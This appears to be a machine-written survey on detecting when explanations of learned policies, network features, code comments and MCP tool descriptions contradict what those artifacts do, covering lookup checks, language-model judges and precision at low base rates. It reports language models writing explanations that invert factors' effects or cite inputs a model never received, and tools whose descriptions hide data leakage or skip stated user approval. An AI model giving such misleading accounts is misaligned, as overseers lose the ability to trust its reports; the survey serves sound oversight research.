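# Detecting when explanations of AI policies and model components contradict what they do

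## What it means for an explanation to contradict a policy

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. Engineers can write one by hand, but the policies that matter here are learned through training, which adjusts a large set of numerical weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can read its rule directly from the weights. The same is true of a component, which is a part of a network that gets its own description. Components include neurons, attention heads (units that carry information from one position in a text to another) and features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many parts, only a few of which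 are active at once.

People who cannot read a model's weights read text about them instead, and language models now help write that text. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to answer an operator's questions about a learned policy, and tests them on a four-tank process-control benchmark. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains a policy that tilts mobile-phone antennas, using a language model to interpret the question and a template to fill in the answer. The answer to "When will you uptilt?" is a list of conditions, such as interference below medium and low throughput. Language models also describe model components. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*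 (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited a sample of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for turning a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into paragraphs of English.

An overseer deciding whether to deploy an AI system relies on explanations she cannot check against the system itself, and some of them are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical error in which, given a text about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but Anthropic acknowledges that a made-up detail about the model's internal reasoning is harder to verify. Yet demand for such explanations is growing. In *Interpretability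 team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers have become more worried that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more of the computation appears in neither.

Programmers know a milder form of the trouble. A programmer puts a comment or a block of documentation next to a function so that colleagues can use the function without reading its code. Then somebody changes the code and leaves the comment alone. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, remark that long experience has taught developers not to trust documentation. But a developer in doubt can open the code. A language model that picks tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software, does not have that option. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world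 MCP Servers*, point out that the model chooses from the descriptions alone and never sees the implementation. The overseer of a learned policy is worse off again. An MCP tool at least has code that some engineer could read, whereas a network's weights contain no line that corresponds to "stop". (Functions, tools, policies and components all go by the name *artifact* from here on: the thing an explanation describes.)

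### Contradiction, omission, vagueness and the wrong cause

A warehouse robot might come with the explanation "The robot stops whenever a person is within two metres", when its learned policy stops only if the person is ahead. The robot does not stop for someone who steps up from the side or walks one metre behind it. The explanation is false in those situations, so it contradicts the policy. This kind of contradiction is an overclaim, an explanation that attributes behaviour to a policy or model component that lacks it.

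Now suppose the sentence were true, but the robot also photographed everyone it met and uploaded the pictures. Nothing in the sentence would be false. Whether this kind of omission counts as an inconsistency is a point on which researchers have made opposite choices. Xu and colleagues sort mismatches between code and documentation into three groups:

- An *over-promise* is documented behaviour that the code lacks. In the Python library pandas, the documentation of one function describes storing a "True" for every successful use of a calculation engine; the code only sets a mode and empties a list.
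- A *direct mismatch* is a logical conflict. One TypeScript function should return the highest index plus one, according to its documentation, and returns the index without adding anything.
- An *under-promise* is code behaviour that the documentation leaves out. A C++ function moves an internal pointer back to the start of a list before fetching an item, and its documentation does not mention the move.

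They then exclude the under-promises, because documentation is supposed to be shorter than code. When they asked language models to find inconsistencies without further guidance, the models flagged most functions, largely because the documentation left out details nobody needs. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, count certain omissions as full inconsistencies. Their opening example is a weather tool whose description doesn't mention that it stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service.

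Both choices make sense for their readers. A programmer fetching an item from a list doesn't need the pointer's history, while someone asking about the weather might well object to a record of the question. So an omission is an inconsistency only if the explanation should have disclosed the behaviour, which depends on what the reader will use the explanation for. Omitting the photographs is an inconsistency, but omitting the order in which the robot polls its sensors probably isn't. A checker can't determine this from the artifact alone, so somebody has to decide beforehand which kinds of behaviour an explanation must mention.

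Vague explanations are hard to contradict because they rule out so little. Hardly any observation could refute "The robot behaves safely around people", for example. Explanations of features can be vague in the same way, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes instructions for a language-model judge to be wary of ones such as "things", "terms" or "important words". Even a fairly exact phrase can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues discuss a neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003" and observe that the phrase could include or exclude 2000 and 2003 themselves. They decided to include them. "Within two metres" is also ambiguous, since the distance might be measured from the robot's centre or from its edge. A checker has to choose one reading before it can test such an explanation, so a contradiction it flags may exist only under that reading.

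The hardest case is a true description of behaviour that gives the wrong cause. For example, a robot might have stopped for every person so far, with the explanation that its camera detects a human shape, when its policy actually responds to the high-visibility vests that all the staff wear. The explanation fits every recorded stop, but the robot does not stop for the first visitor without a vest. The explanation lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produces the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation seems to a person. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all.

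Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network *encodes* from information that it *uses*. A neuron may fire on exactly the years in its description even though the rest of the network does not use it. They test for use by giving the neuron the value it would have had on a different input and checking whether the output changes to match. An action policy can likewise learn to state the right reason without acting on it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the agreement between a policy's stated reasons and the correct labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but warns against reading this as a gain in faithfulness.

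In practice, this case differs from the others in its oracle, the source of correct answers used to grade a claim. The policy itself can be the oracle for a claim about behaviour. For example, researchers can test a claim that a robot will stop in a certain situation by putting it in that situation. Claims about causes in a language model have no observable ground truth, according to Sun. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, whose results can disagree.

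### A formal definition, and what it needs for a policy with exceptions

Shi and colleagues give the most explicit definition of inconsistency for tools. Write Φ for what a tool does (its functionality) and Ψ for its effects on the surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends. Each has a claimed version, taken from the description, and an actual version, taken from the code. The description is inconsistent with the code if

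Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

The definition is deliberately stricter about functions than about effects. The claimed and actual functions must be the same, but the actual effects only have to be among the declared ones, so a description may warn about an effect that never occurs. The paper derives seven subtypes from these two requirements and illustrates nearly all of them with one imaginary tool, described as "Search local files by name".

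| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim is a proper part of Φ_act | The code also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act is a proper part of Φ_claim | Description: "Search local and cloud files by name"; the code searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim and Φ_act have nothing in common | The code deletes the file |
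| Ambiguous functionality | The description does not pick out one function | Description: "Process local files"; the code searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undeclared cost exceeds a limit τ | The code first builds an index of the whole disk |
| State mutation | An undeclared lasting change | The code opens the search folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leakage | An undeclared flow of sensitive data to the outside | The code uploads the user's query to a remote server |

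The robot's explanation counts as overclaimed functionality, because the robot stops in only some of the situations in which it is supposed to. The list has a small gap. If a tool is described as doing A and B but actually does B and C, the description is inconsistent by the general definition but fits none of the first three rows. A checker could report it as both an overclaim and an undeclared function.

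A larger difficulty is that these conditions suit code, where a function either searches the cloud or does not, while learned policies have exceptions. Terra and colleagues note that people may read a condition in an explanation as a strict rule and expect the same action whenever it holds, although the policy can act differently under the same condition because the explanation reduces continuous measurements to levels like "low" and "medium". When they converted their antenna explanations back into rules, the most accurate set chose the policy's action in about 80% of recorded states. If Φ_claim must equal Φ_act exactly, that explanation is inconsistent, and so is nearly every other short explanation of a learned policy, which makes the definition no help in finding the bad ones.

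The three subtypes that compare functions therefore need changing. For overclaims, the natural substitute is a violation rate, which measures how often the policy does something else when the explanation predicts a certain action, with situations weighted by how frequently they come up. An explanation is an overclaim if this rate exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. Undeclared functionality can work the same way, with the tolerance applied to behaviour outside the description. Misclaimed functionality needs a new test, since two unrelated rules will sometimes agree by chance. A workable test is whether the explanation predicts the policy's actions any better than a guess based on how common each action is.

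One overall rate is not enough, though. Suppose nine in ten of the people who come within two metres of the robot approach from the front. The explanation is then right in 90% of encounters, but it would be just as accurate for a robot that fails to stop for a random tenth of people from any direction. When someone comes from behind, the random robot fails one time in ten and the original robot fails every time. The tolerance therefore has to hold within each kind of situation, here each direction of approach. To check that, somebody has to suspect that direction matters or find it out by sampling the robot's states.

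The other subtypes need less work. Ambiguity carries over, but it now also covers frequency words. For example, "usually stops" is unclear until someone specifies whether stopping 60% of the time is enough. Resource overconsumption already includes a limit, so the only new decision is whether to apply it to the average run or the worst one. State mutation and data leakage should probably stay strict, because an average would hide rare violations, such as a policy uploading private data once in ten thousand runs.

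### When a check runs, and how to score it

Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, distinguish post hoc checks from just-in-time checks. A post hoc check uses only the current explanation and artifact. A just-in-time check runs when the artifact changes, so it can also compare the new version with the old. In one of their examples, a comment says that a method returns an array, and a developer changes the method to return a Set, which is a different kind of collection. The edit shows which word in the comment has become false. In another, a developer changes the type of an input but not its purpose, and the comment is still accurate. A change to the artifact is therefore a reason to recheck the explanation, but it doesn't establish a contradiction.

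Just-in-time checks look for drift, the inconsistency that arises when an artifact changes but its explanation is not updated. They depend on the old explanation having matched the old artifact. That is often a fair assumption for a comment that a programmer wrote alongside the code, but much less so for an AI-written explanation that nobody checked. If the robot's sentence was false before retraining and is equally false afterward, comparing the two versions will not reveal the error.

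Whichever moment it runs at, a check makes two kinds of mistake. It misses inconsistencies, and it flags sound explanations. *Recall*, r, is the share of real inconsistencies that it flags. *Specificity*, s, is the share of sound explanations that it leaves alone. The person who has to go through the flags cares most about *precision*, the share of flags that are right, and precision also depends on the *base rate*, π, the share of all the explanations checked that are really inconsistent. (Some work on neurons uses "precision" and "recall" for how well one description predicts one neuron's firing, which is a different quantity.)

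Out of all explanations, a fraction πr are inconsistent and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π)(1 − s) are sound and flagged anyway. So

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

Suppose a check has recall r and specificity s both equal to 0.9. If half the explanations are inconsistent, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If only 2% are inconsistent, precision falls to about 0.16. In a batch of 1,000 explanations, the check would then flag 18 of the 20 inconsistent ones, but also 98 of the 980 consistent ones. Restoring precision to 0.90 at that base rate, with the same recall, would require a specificity of about 0.998, or about two false alarms in the whole batch.

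A check that flags everything has r = 1 and s = 0, so the formula gives a precision equal to the base rate. Xu and colleagues report a case close to this, in which an earlier detector flagged all 500 Java functions they gave it and had a precision of 0.08 in a hand-checked sample. Their lower bound for the base rate across four programming languages is 11%.

Test sets often contain a much higher share of inconsistencies than real-world data. Shi and colleagues labelled 400 pairs of descriptions and code by hand and found 197 inconsistent, whereas their detector, DCIChecker, flagged 11.2% of the usable pairs collected from real servers. A check with recall r and specificity s both equal to 0.9 would have a precision of about 0.90 on the labelled set, but 0.53 at a base rate of 11.2%.

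## Looking up the names, numbers and rules an explanation states

A program can check some claims in an explanation by looking them up. For example, if a comment mentions a function called `free_irq()`, the program can search the code for a function with that name. The program first extracts the claim and puts it into a fixed form, such as a name, a file path, a number or a rule template with its blanks filled in. It then searches the artifact for the matching item and flags the explanation if the item is missing or different. The search is mechanical, but working out what a sentence claims is harder and causes a large share of the false alarms.

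### Rules in comments

The idea dates back to *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007), which started from comments like "Caller must hold instance lock!" in a Linux driver. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and the caller is whatever code invokes the function below the comment. Another function in the same driver called that function without taking the lock, a bug the Linux developers have since fixed.

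Tan and colleagues found 3,981 lines of Linux comments containing the word "lock", and 1,826 that also contained a word like "acquire" or "hold". Many of the 1,826 state no rule. For example, "returns -EBUSY if a lock is held" only describes a return value. So they labelled about 540 comments by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into 12 templates, such as "⟨R⟩ must be claimed before entering ⟨F⟩" and its negative. Their tool fills in F from the function definition next to the comment and R from the object of the verb.

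It then checks each rule by static analysis, reading the code without running it (a later tool, @tComment, turns comments into tests instead). Starting from the program's entry points, the tool follows the possible paths through the code and tracks whether the lock is held where the rule applies. If the code obeys a rule in more than about 80% of the relevant places, the tool treats the exceptions as bugs. If the code breaks the rule in more than 75% of them, the tool reports a bad comment. It leaves out anything in between.

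The tool extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache and produced 98 reports. Tan and colleagues judged 60 of the reports correct (a precision of 61%) and classified 33 of those as bugs and 27 as bad comments. Some of the 38 false alarms came from misread comments, and others from the analysis losing track of locks stored inside larger data structures.

The counting rule is a guess about which side is wrong, and the same question arises when an explanation contradicts a policy. If the warehouse robot stops for only 95% of the people who come within two metres, the sentence "stops whenever a person is within two metres" may fairly describe what its designers wanted, and the training may be at fault.

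### Names that no longer exist

A name is easier to check than a rule, but an unmatched name is weak evidence of an error. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) searched the comments in the Linux kernel for references to functions that no longer exist. One comment from January 2010 mentions `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, which a developer deleted that April. The comment stayed for more than fifteen years, next to a branch of code that could never run.

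Their tool, ReCite, collects every word followed by a pair of brackets and looks for a function of that name. It found 83,241 such mentions, of which 8,258 had no match. But 7,177 of those had lacked a match even when somebody first wrote the comment. Annotators read 400 of them and found:

| What the unmatched name was | Share |
|---|---|
| Something in the kernel that is not a function, such as "kexec()" used as a verb | 38% |
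| An abbreviation or wildcard for real functions | 28% |
| A function that really was missing, about half of them typing errors | 17% |
| Something defined outside the kernel | 11% |
| An existing function that the search had missed | 6% |

ReCite therefore concentrates on names that matched something when the comment was written. A language model identifies which function the comment referred to and traces it through the version history, including any renamings, to its removal. This leaves 869 flags. In a sample of 200, annotators judged 178 correct, a precision of 89%. Nine of the 22 false alarms were accurate notes on past changes to the code. Sun and colleagues also submitted 75 patches, some written entirely by hand, and the kernel's maintainers have accepted 50.

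The filter misses more references than the reported scores suggest. Annotators read 200 of the 82,372 mentions that ReCite had not flagged and found two that needed repair. Sun and colleagues report a recall of 98.9%, but their test set contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged mentions, while in the kernel the unflagged ones outnumber the flagged by almost a hundred to one. Two in 200 would mean roughly 820 missed references, against about 770 correct flags, so recall across the whole kernel is probably closer to 50%, although two cases are so few that anything between 20% and 90% is compatible with them. ReCite never traced the two missed names because they were already wrong when they were first written.

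### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers now write similar text for coding agents, in files with names like CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md that describe a project. An agent reads these files at the start of every session and may act on a stale name without any visible error. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) examined whether DOCER, a tool Treude had earlier helped build for wikis and README files (a project's introductory pages), would work on these files unchanged. DOCER extracts anything that looks like a name from the code and searches for it in two versions of the code, the current one and the one from when the file was first added. It counts a name as stale if the name appears only in the older version.

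In 612 files from 356 projects, DOCER extracted 29,454 candidates and found 18,048 of them in the older code. It flagged 230 as stale, and 82 projects (23%) had at least one flag. One author inspected 50 flags and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and six ambiguous. The false flags were mostly ordinary words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. The untuned tool was therefore right about two times in three, which is accurate enough to be useful in a routine check.

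Like ReCite, though, DOCER would miss a detail that a language model had made up from the start. It discards any name that appears in neither version, because most of those names are noise. Any check that relies on an earlier version having been right would miss such a detail too.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) took up a problem that Treude and Baltes had left open, checking claims about a project's architecture. Ghimire and Damian extracted 41,090 file and folder paths from 3,602 instruction files and looked up each one in the current code, whether or not it had ever existed. The lookup failed for 2,182 of them (5.3%). They reviewed 180 of these missing paths by hand and judged only 42% to be real errors. Others were placeholders or weren't paths in the project at all. They estimate that the true error rate is 2.2%.

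Because this check keeps claims that never matched anything, it gives an idea of what the history filter loses. About 56% of the real errors had been wrong from the start. These errors are also much harder to pick out, because 31% of the missing paths that had never existed were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 sampled paths that had existed and then vanished.

Ghimire and Damian also checked rules, using much the same method as Tan and colleagues but with a language model instead of a trained classifier. Their rules restrict which parts of a program may import (load and use) which others. A keyword filter picked 1,645 sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 357 rules among them. Only about half of the rules were specific enough to check, which gave 184 after splitting the compound ones. Claude translated each checkable rule into a list of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed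 every translation. An ordinary program then checked the import statements in the code against these lists.

The program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, and human review confirmed 33. Its precision was 65%, only slightly better than the 2007 tool's 61%, although the two tools checked different rules. In 15 of the 18 false alarms, the formal version of the rule did not match the sentence or had lost an exception. Five of 40 rules the program had passed were also broken, which suggests it caught about two-thirds of the broken rules.

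Not all of the confirmed cases are mistakes. One file contains the rule "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it", written when the project imported MUI, a library of interface parts, in 132 places. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Rules like the one about MUI are false as descriptions of the code but may still be good instructions, so someone has to decide how a sentence is meant before interpreting a mismatch. For example, "the robot gives way to people" could be a specification of what the robot should do or an observer's description of what it does.

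### Statements about the inside of a language model

Interpretability researchers have started to use the same method. Their tools produce heatmaps and graphs that few people can read, so Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, have a language model describe them in prose. Their web application, ELIA, studies OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, in three ways:

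- Attribution estimates how much each word of the input influenced each word of the output.
- Function-vector analysis compares the model's internal state with its average state on known tasks, such as naming a country's capital.
- Circuit tracing follows activity from feature to feature through the model's layers.

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the explanation from the resulting charts. ELIA then prompts Qwen to list the factual claims in that explanation. For a numerical claim, such as which layer had the highest activation, a program compares the claim with the stored data. For an abstract claim, such as "early layers handle syntax", ELIA prompts Qwen again to judge whether the claim is plausible given the data.

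| Explanation of | Statements verified |
|---|---|
| Saliency (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a word's representation) | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Integrated gradients (that sensitivity, added up between a blank input and the real one) | 56 of 61 (92%) |
| Occlusion (what changes when a word is hidden) | 66 of 75 (88%) |
| Function vectors, four kinds of explanation together | 150 of 155 (97%) |
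| Circuits, three kinds together | 297 of 308 (96%) |

These are pass rates, and a statement can pass even when the check doesn't test its main claim. In one example about the capital of France, Qwen wrote that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the correct answer, "Paris". ELIA marked the statement as verified because the average attribution score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it connected the other two words.

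Qwen, the fact-checker, is even less strict with abstract claims. One explanation described high activation in the late layers as a sign that the model was confident in its answer. Qwen accepted this on the general principle that late layers combine information, although nobody had measured confidence. Eidt and Feldhus recognise the danger of letting a model grade itself, so they constrain Qwen with fixed rules, lists of permitted synonyms and settings that make its verdicts repeatable, but those settings also make its errors repeatable.

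The problem is clearest with feature names. Qwen's explanation mentioned a feature for "country-related terms" in layer 10, and ELIA confirmed this by finding a feature there labelled "Identifying country-related terms". But Qwen had also generated that label, from the words that activated the feature most strongly, so the statement would have passed even if the label were wrong. In a separate experiment, Eidt and Feldhus switched off the features and paths that the circuit analysis had picked out, and the output changed far more than when they switched off random ones. This is good evidence that those parts affect the output, but it doesn't test whether the features are labelled correctly.

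Even a proper numerical match shows only that the text agrees with the analysis, which may misdescribe the model. Saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion estimate influence in different ways, and they can rank different words as most important. Since ELIA compares each explanation with the method behind it, two explanations that contradict each other could both pass.

A lookup can establish that a feature exists in a network, how active it was on a given text and which other features it connects to, but finding out what it responds to takes experiments. The feature has a position and a set of weights, and a label such as "country-related terms" is a note that an analyst or an analyst's language model has attached. Changing the note doesn't change the network. In code, by contrast, names are part of how the program works. If a programmer renames a function and misses one of the calls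 to it, the program usually fails to build or crashes.

### Which claims about a policy can be looked up

Policies fall somewhere between code and network components. Their inputs often have real names, such as distance or speed, even when nothing between input and action does. For the warehouse robot, the possibilities look like this:

| Claim | Where to look | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
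| "It stops at 2.0 metres" | The thresholds in a decision tree | Whether the tree matches the policy |
| "It ignores the colour of clothing" | The list of inputs | Nothing, if no input carries colour |
| "Distance matters more than speed" | A table of importance scores | Whether the scores are right |
| "It usually gives way to people" | Nowhere | Only trials can test the claim |

Looking up a threshold requires a policy written as explicit comparisons. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents policies as decision trees, in which each branching point compares a named variable with a constant. If the robot ran such a tree, a program could search it for the figure of two metres. The program would have to read the whole branch, however, because the test "distance below 2.0" might sit underneath the test "person ahead". In that case, a search for the number alone would accept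 the false explanation.

Often the tree only imitates a network. *ReShap* (2026) presents such trees for several simulated tasks. In LunarLander, where the policy lands a spacecraft, the trees split on position, velocity, angle and leg contact, so a threshold stated in an explanation can be checked against them. In the Atari games, they split on 16 quantities called F1 to F16, which a network computed from the screen image. A claim that the player turns when a ghost is near has no counterpart in a tree that tests F7. The paper also prints only three levels of each tree but reports accuracy for the full trees, so a claim might match the printed tree but not hold in the full one.

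An explanation can be refuted most securely when it claims that a decision depended on an input the model never received. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain automated decisions, such as refusing a loan. (These decision models learned from past cases rather than from rewards, but like policies, they map a situation to a decision.) One decision model predicted which students would fail without receiving any information about their health, and the instructions to the language models stated this. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poorer health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome. Checking the list of inputs is enough to refute those claims, but it can't confirm that an input affected a decision, because a model can receive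 an input and not use it.

Claims about which inputs mattered most are usually checked against a table from SHAP, a method that scores how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes the basic procedure, in which one language model writes the explanation, another extracts its claims, and a program compares them with the table. In an example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), about a student's chance of passing, the program caught three errors: the explanation gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures.

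This kind of lookup is best at catching errors that sound plausible. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction of influence 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini only 71.2%. Across the five models, 86% of the wrong directions presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. A reader would probably have accepted this, because longer experience suggests commitment.

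Extraction is again the weak point, though less so than with comments. The extracting model in that study got everything right in 94 of 100 explanations. He and Martens found that their extractors misread correct explanations as wrong, and reduced the problem by taking a majority vote among five models. Vagueness is harder to deal with. If a text says "many absences" where the table has 14, He and Martens count the missing number as correct, while Van den Bulck and colleagues leave it out of the score. Under both methods, a language model can avoid the check on numbers by leaving them out of its explanation.

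All of these scores measure agreement with the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* states that they measure faithfulness to the model only assuming the table is fully faithful. An explanation could rank distance above speed, as the table does, and still be wrong about the robot. To check, someone would have to vary the distance and speed and observe when the robot stops.

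## Asking a language model whether text and artifact agree

Many explanations contain claims that a program cannot check by looking them up. On a real MCP server, Shi and colleagues found a tool that submits orders to a trading exchange. According to its description, a "confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. A lookup would find nothing wrong, since the exchange exists and the function does submit orders. To catch the error, a checker has to know what an approval step looks like in code and recognize that this code lacks one.

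A consistency checker reads the text and the artifact together and labels them consistent or inconsistent. Researchers first trained classifiers to do this. More recent checkers ask a general language model, called a *judge* in this role.

### Classifiers trained on developers' edits

Dau, Guo and Bui (2023) built *DocChecker* on UniXcoder, a fairly small model (124 million parameters) already trained on code and text. The tool labels a function's comment as consistent or inconsistent with the code, and writes a new comment if the label is "inconsistent". They trained it on three tasks at once: giving matching code and text similar internal representations, telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, and summarising code in a sentence.

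The DocChecker team then trained its model further on Java comments that Panthaplackel and colleagues had collected from before and after real edits. Each example pairs the new code with the old comment. A pair counts as inconsistent if the developer rewrote the comment during the edit, and consistent if the developer left it alone. On a test set with equal numbers of both, DocChecker was right 72.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which had no training on these data, was right 64.6% of the time at best.

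Rong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, trained a much larger model, CodeLlama, on the same data to produce C4RLLaMA. It writes its verdict before any corrected comment, so a wrong verdict makes the rest of the answer wrong too. They therefore gave the verdict half the weight in training. They also discouraged the model from becoming too certain of any label, because some of the labels are wrong. C4RLLaMA reached 94.0% precision and 84.6% recall, while GPT-4, without extra training, reached 59.2% precision and 81.7% recall.

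C4RLLaMA is the detector that flagged all 500 Java functions in the test by Xu and colleagues. They also graded a sample of its flags on the original test set by hand, using the same standard, and found a precision of 0.83, against 0.08 on the real functions. The stricter grading therefore explains little of the drop in precision. The inconsistent examples had artificially paired old comments with new code. C4RLLaMA had learned to recognise these pairs, but this did not carry over to comments and code that actually appear together in a project. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) reported that detectors of this kind also did poorly on comments written by language models.

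### Two opposite questions and an arbiter

DCIChecker, the detector that Shi and colleagues built for MCP tools, needs no training of its own. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and works in five steps:

1. It scans a server's code for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python, and extracts each tool's name, input format, description and starting function.
2. It collects the code that the starting function can reach, following calls into the rest of the project up to three levels deep and skipping routine libraries. It lists separately any calls that touch the network, files or stored settings.
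3. It gives the judge the role of a specialist in finding *faithful* descriptions and asks whether the description is consistent with the code.
4. In a separate query, it gives the judge the role of a specialist in finding *unfaithful* descriptions and asks whether the description is inconsistent with the code.
5. If both answers carry the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, even only in the subtype of inconsistency, a third query shows the judge both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision. Its instructions are to study the code and the description before either set of reasons, and to consider whether the alleged problem is "a trivial nitpick".

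Collecting the reachable code matters because a judge tends to raise false alarms about code it wasn't given. Xu and colleagues gave their judge one function at a time, and 35% of its false alarms occurred because it lacked information about what another function did. In one case, the documentation described printing "bug information" and the code printed the result of `info()`. The judge flagged a mismatch because it couldn't determine from the code it was given that `info()` produced bug information. Following calls three levels deep is usually enough to avoid this in MCP tools. In about 85% of the tools Shi and colleagues measured, the chain of calls ended within two levels, and at the third level fewer than 5% of the calls led to more of the project's own code.

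They tested the two questions separately and together on the 400 pairs they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reversed question only | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both questions, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

Reversing the question raised the number of flags from 97 to 250, with the same model, pairs and list of subtypes. When instructed to look for faithful descriptions, the judge failed to flag more than half of the unfaithful ones.

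Arbitration was necessary for 153 pairs. This is the difference between the 250 pairs flagged by the reversed question and the 97 flagged by the direct one, which suggests that the reversed question flagged the same 97 pairs and 153 more. If so, 104 of the 153 were real inconsistencies, of which the arbiter kept 99, and 49 were false alarms, of which it dismissed 45. This breakdown is reconstructed from the published totals, and the same reasoning fails for a second test set of 560 partly artificial pairs, where the reported number of arbitrations is lower than the flag counts allow.

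On either reading, the arbiter did much better than a compromise between the two questions would have. It is less clear that the opposing questions caused the improvement. Shi and colleagues did not try a single, neutrally worded question that included the warning about nitpicks. Such a question might have done nearly as well with less than half as many queries.

### The survey and the cases it missed

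Shi and colleagues then ran DCIChecker on 17,030 pairs of descriptions and code from real MCP servers, and it flagged 1,907 of them. Overclaims were the most common type, at 35.4% of the flags. About 8% of the servers (183) accounted for 60% of the flags. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because tools on the same server share templates and writing habits, so one developer's mistake turns up repeatedly. Someone checking explanations in bulk therefore has reason to look closely at everything from a source that has already produced a few bad ones.

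The recall of 97.46% does not apply to this survey, for the same reason that ReCite's reported recall did not apply to the whole Linux kernel. Annotators found 8 false alarms among 200 pairs that DCIChecker had flagged and 5 missed inconsistencies among 200 that it had passed, but in the survey it passed 15,123 pairs, nearly eight times as many as it flagged. Scaled up to the survey, the counts become:

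found ≈ 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

missed ≈ 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

Shi and colleagues do not report this figure, which is recalculated from their counts. It is imprecise, because five missed cases in 200 are compatible with a recall from about 68% to 93%. Precision stays at 96%, and the estimated share of inconsistent tools rises from 11.2% to about 13%.

The same correction lowers the reversed question's precision much more. At least 50 of its 250 flags fell on pairs that the full method had passed, and only five of those were right. Across the whole survey, the reversed question's precision would be between 36% and 39%, and it would flag roughly a third of all tools. However, its five correct flags were all the inconsistencies that the full method missed. An auditor who wanted to find more of the missing 378 could start with the pairs on which the arbiter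 overruled the reversed question, since about one in ten of them is inconsistent.

The reversed question's perfect recall is somewhat suspect, though. It means that the annotators found no inconsistency among the pairs that the question had passed. There may have been none, but the annotators were validating a tool's output and may have overlooked problems that the tool had not flagged. If so, the true recall of every method is lower.

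### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

Subtler changes to a prompt than reversing the question also have large effects. Xu and colleagues tried several prompts on 1,991 functions from 20 software projects. One prompt defined over-promises, direct mismatches and under-promises, and told the judge not to report under-promises. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 flagged 91% to 97% of functions, depending on the programming language, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. In a smaller test, under-promises made up more than a quarter of what the judge reported, despite the instruction.

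Letting the judge report omissions and then discarding those reports worked. In the final prompt, the judge fills in a form in which it summarises the documentation and the code, then answers a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of mismatch, including whether some of the code is undocumented. A program deletes the answer to that last question. This seems to help because the judge reports some problem in almost every case, and the form lets it do so in an answer that is not counted. The share of functions flagged fell to between 14% and 19% with Llama, and between 17% and 24% with GPT-4.1. On 52 functions that two annotators had labelled beforehand, precision rose from 0.12 to 0.71 while recall fell from 1 to 0.71, although only six or seven of those functions were really inconsistent.

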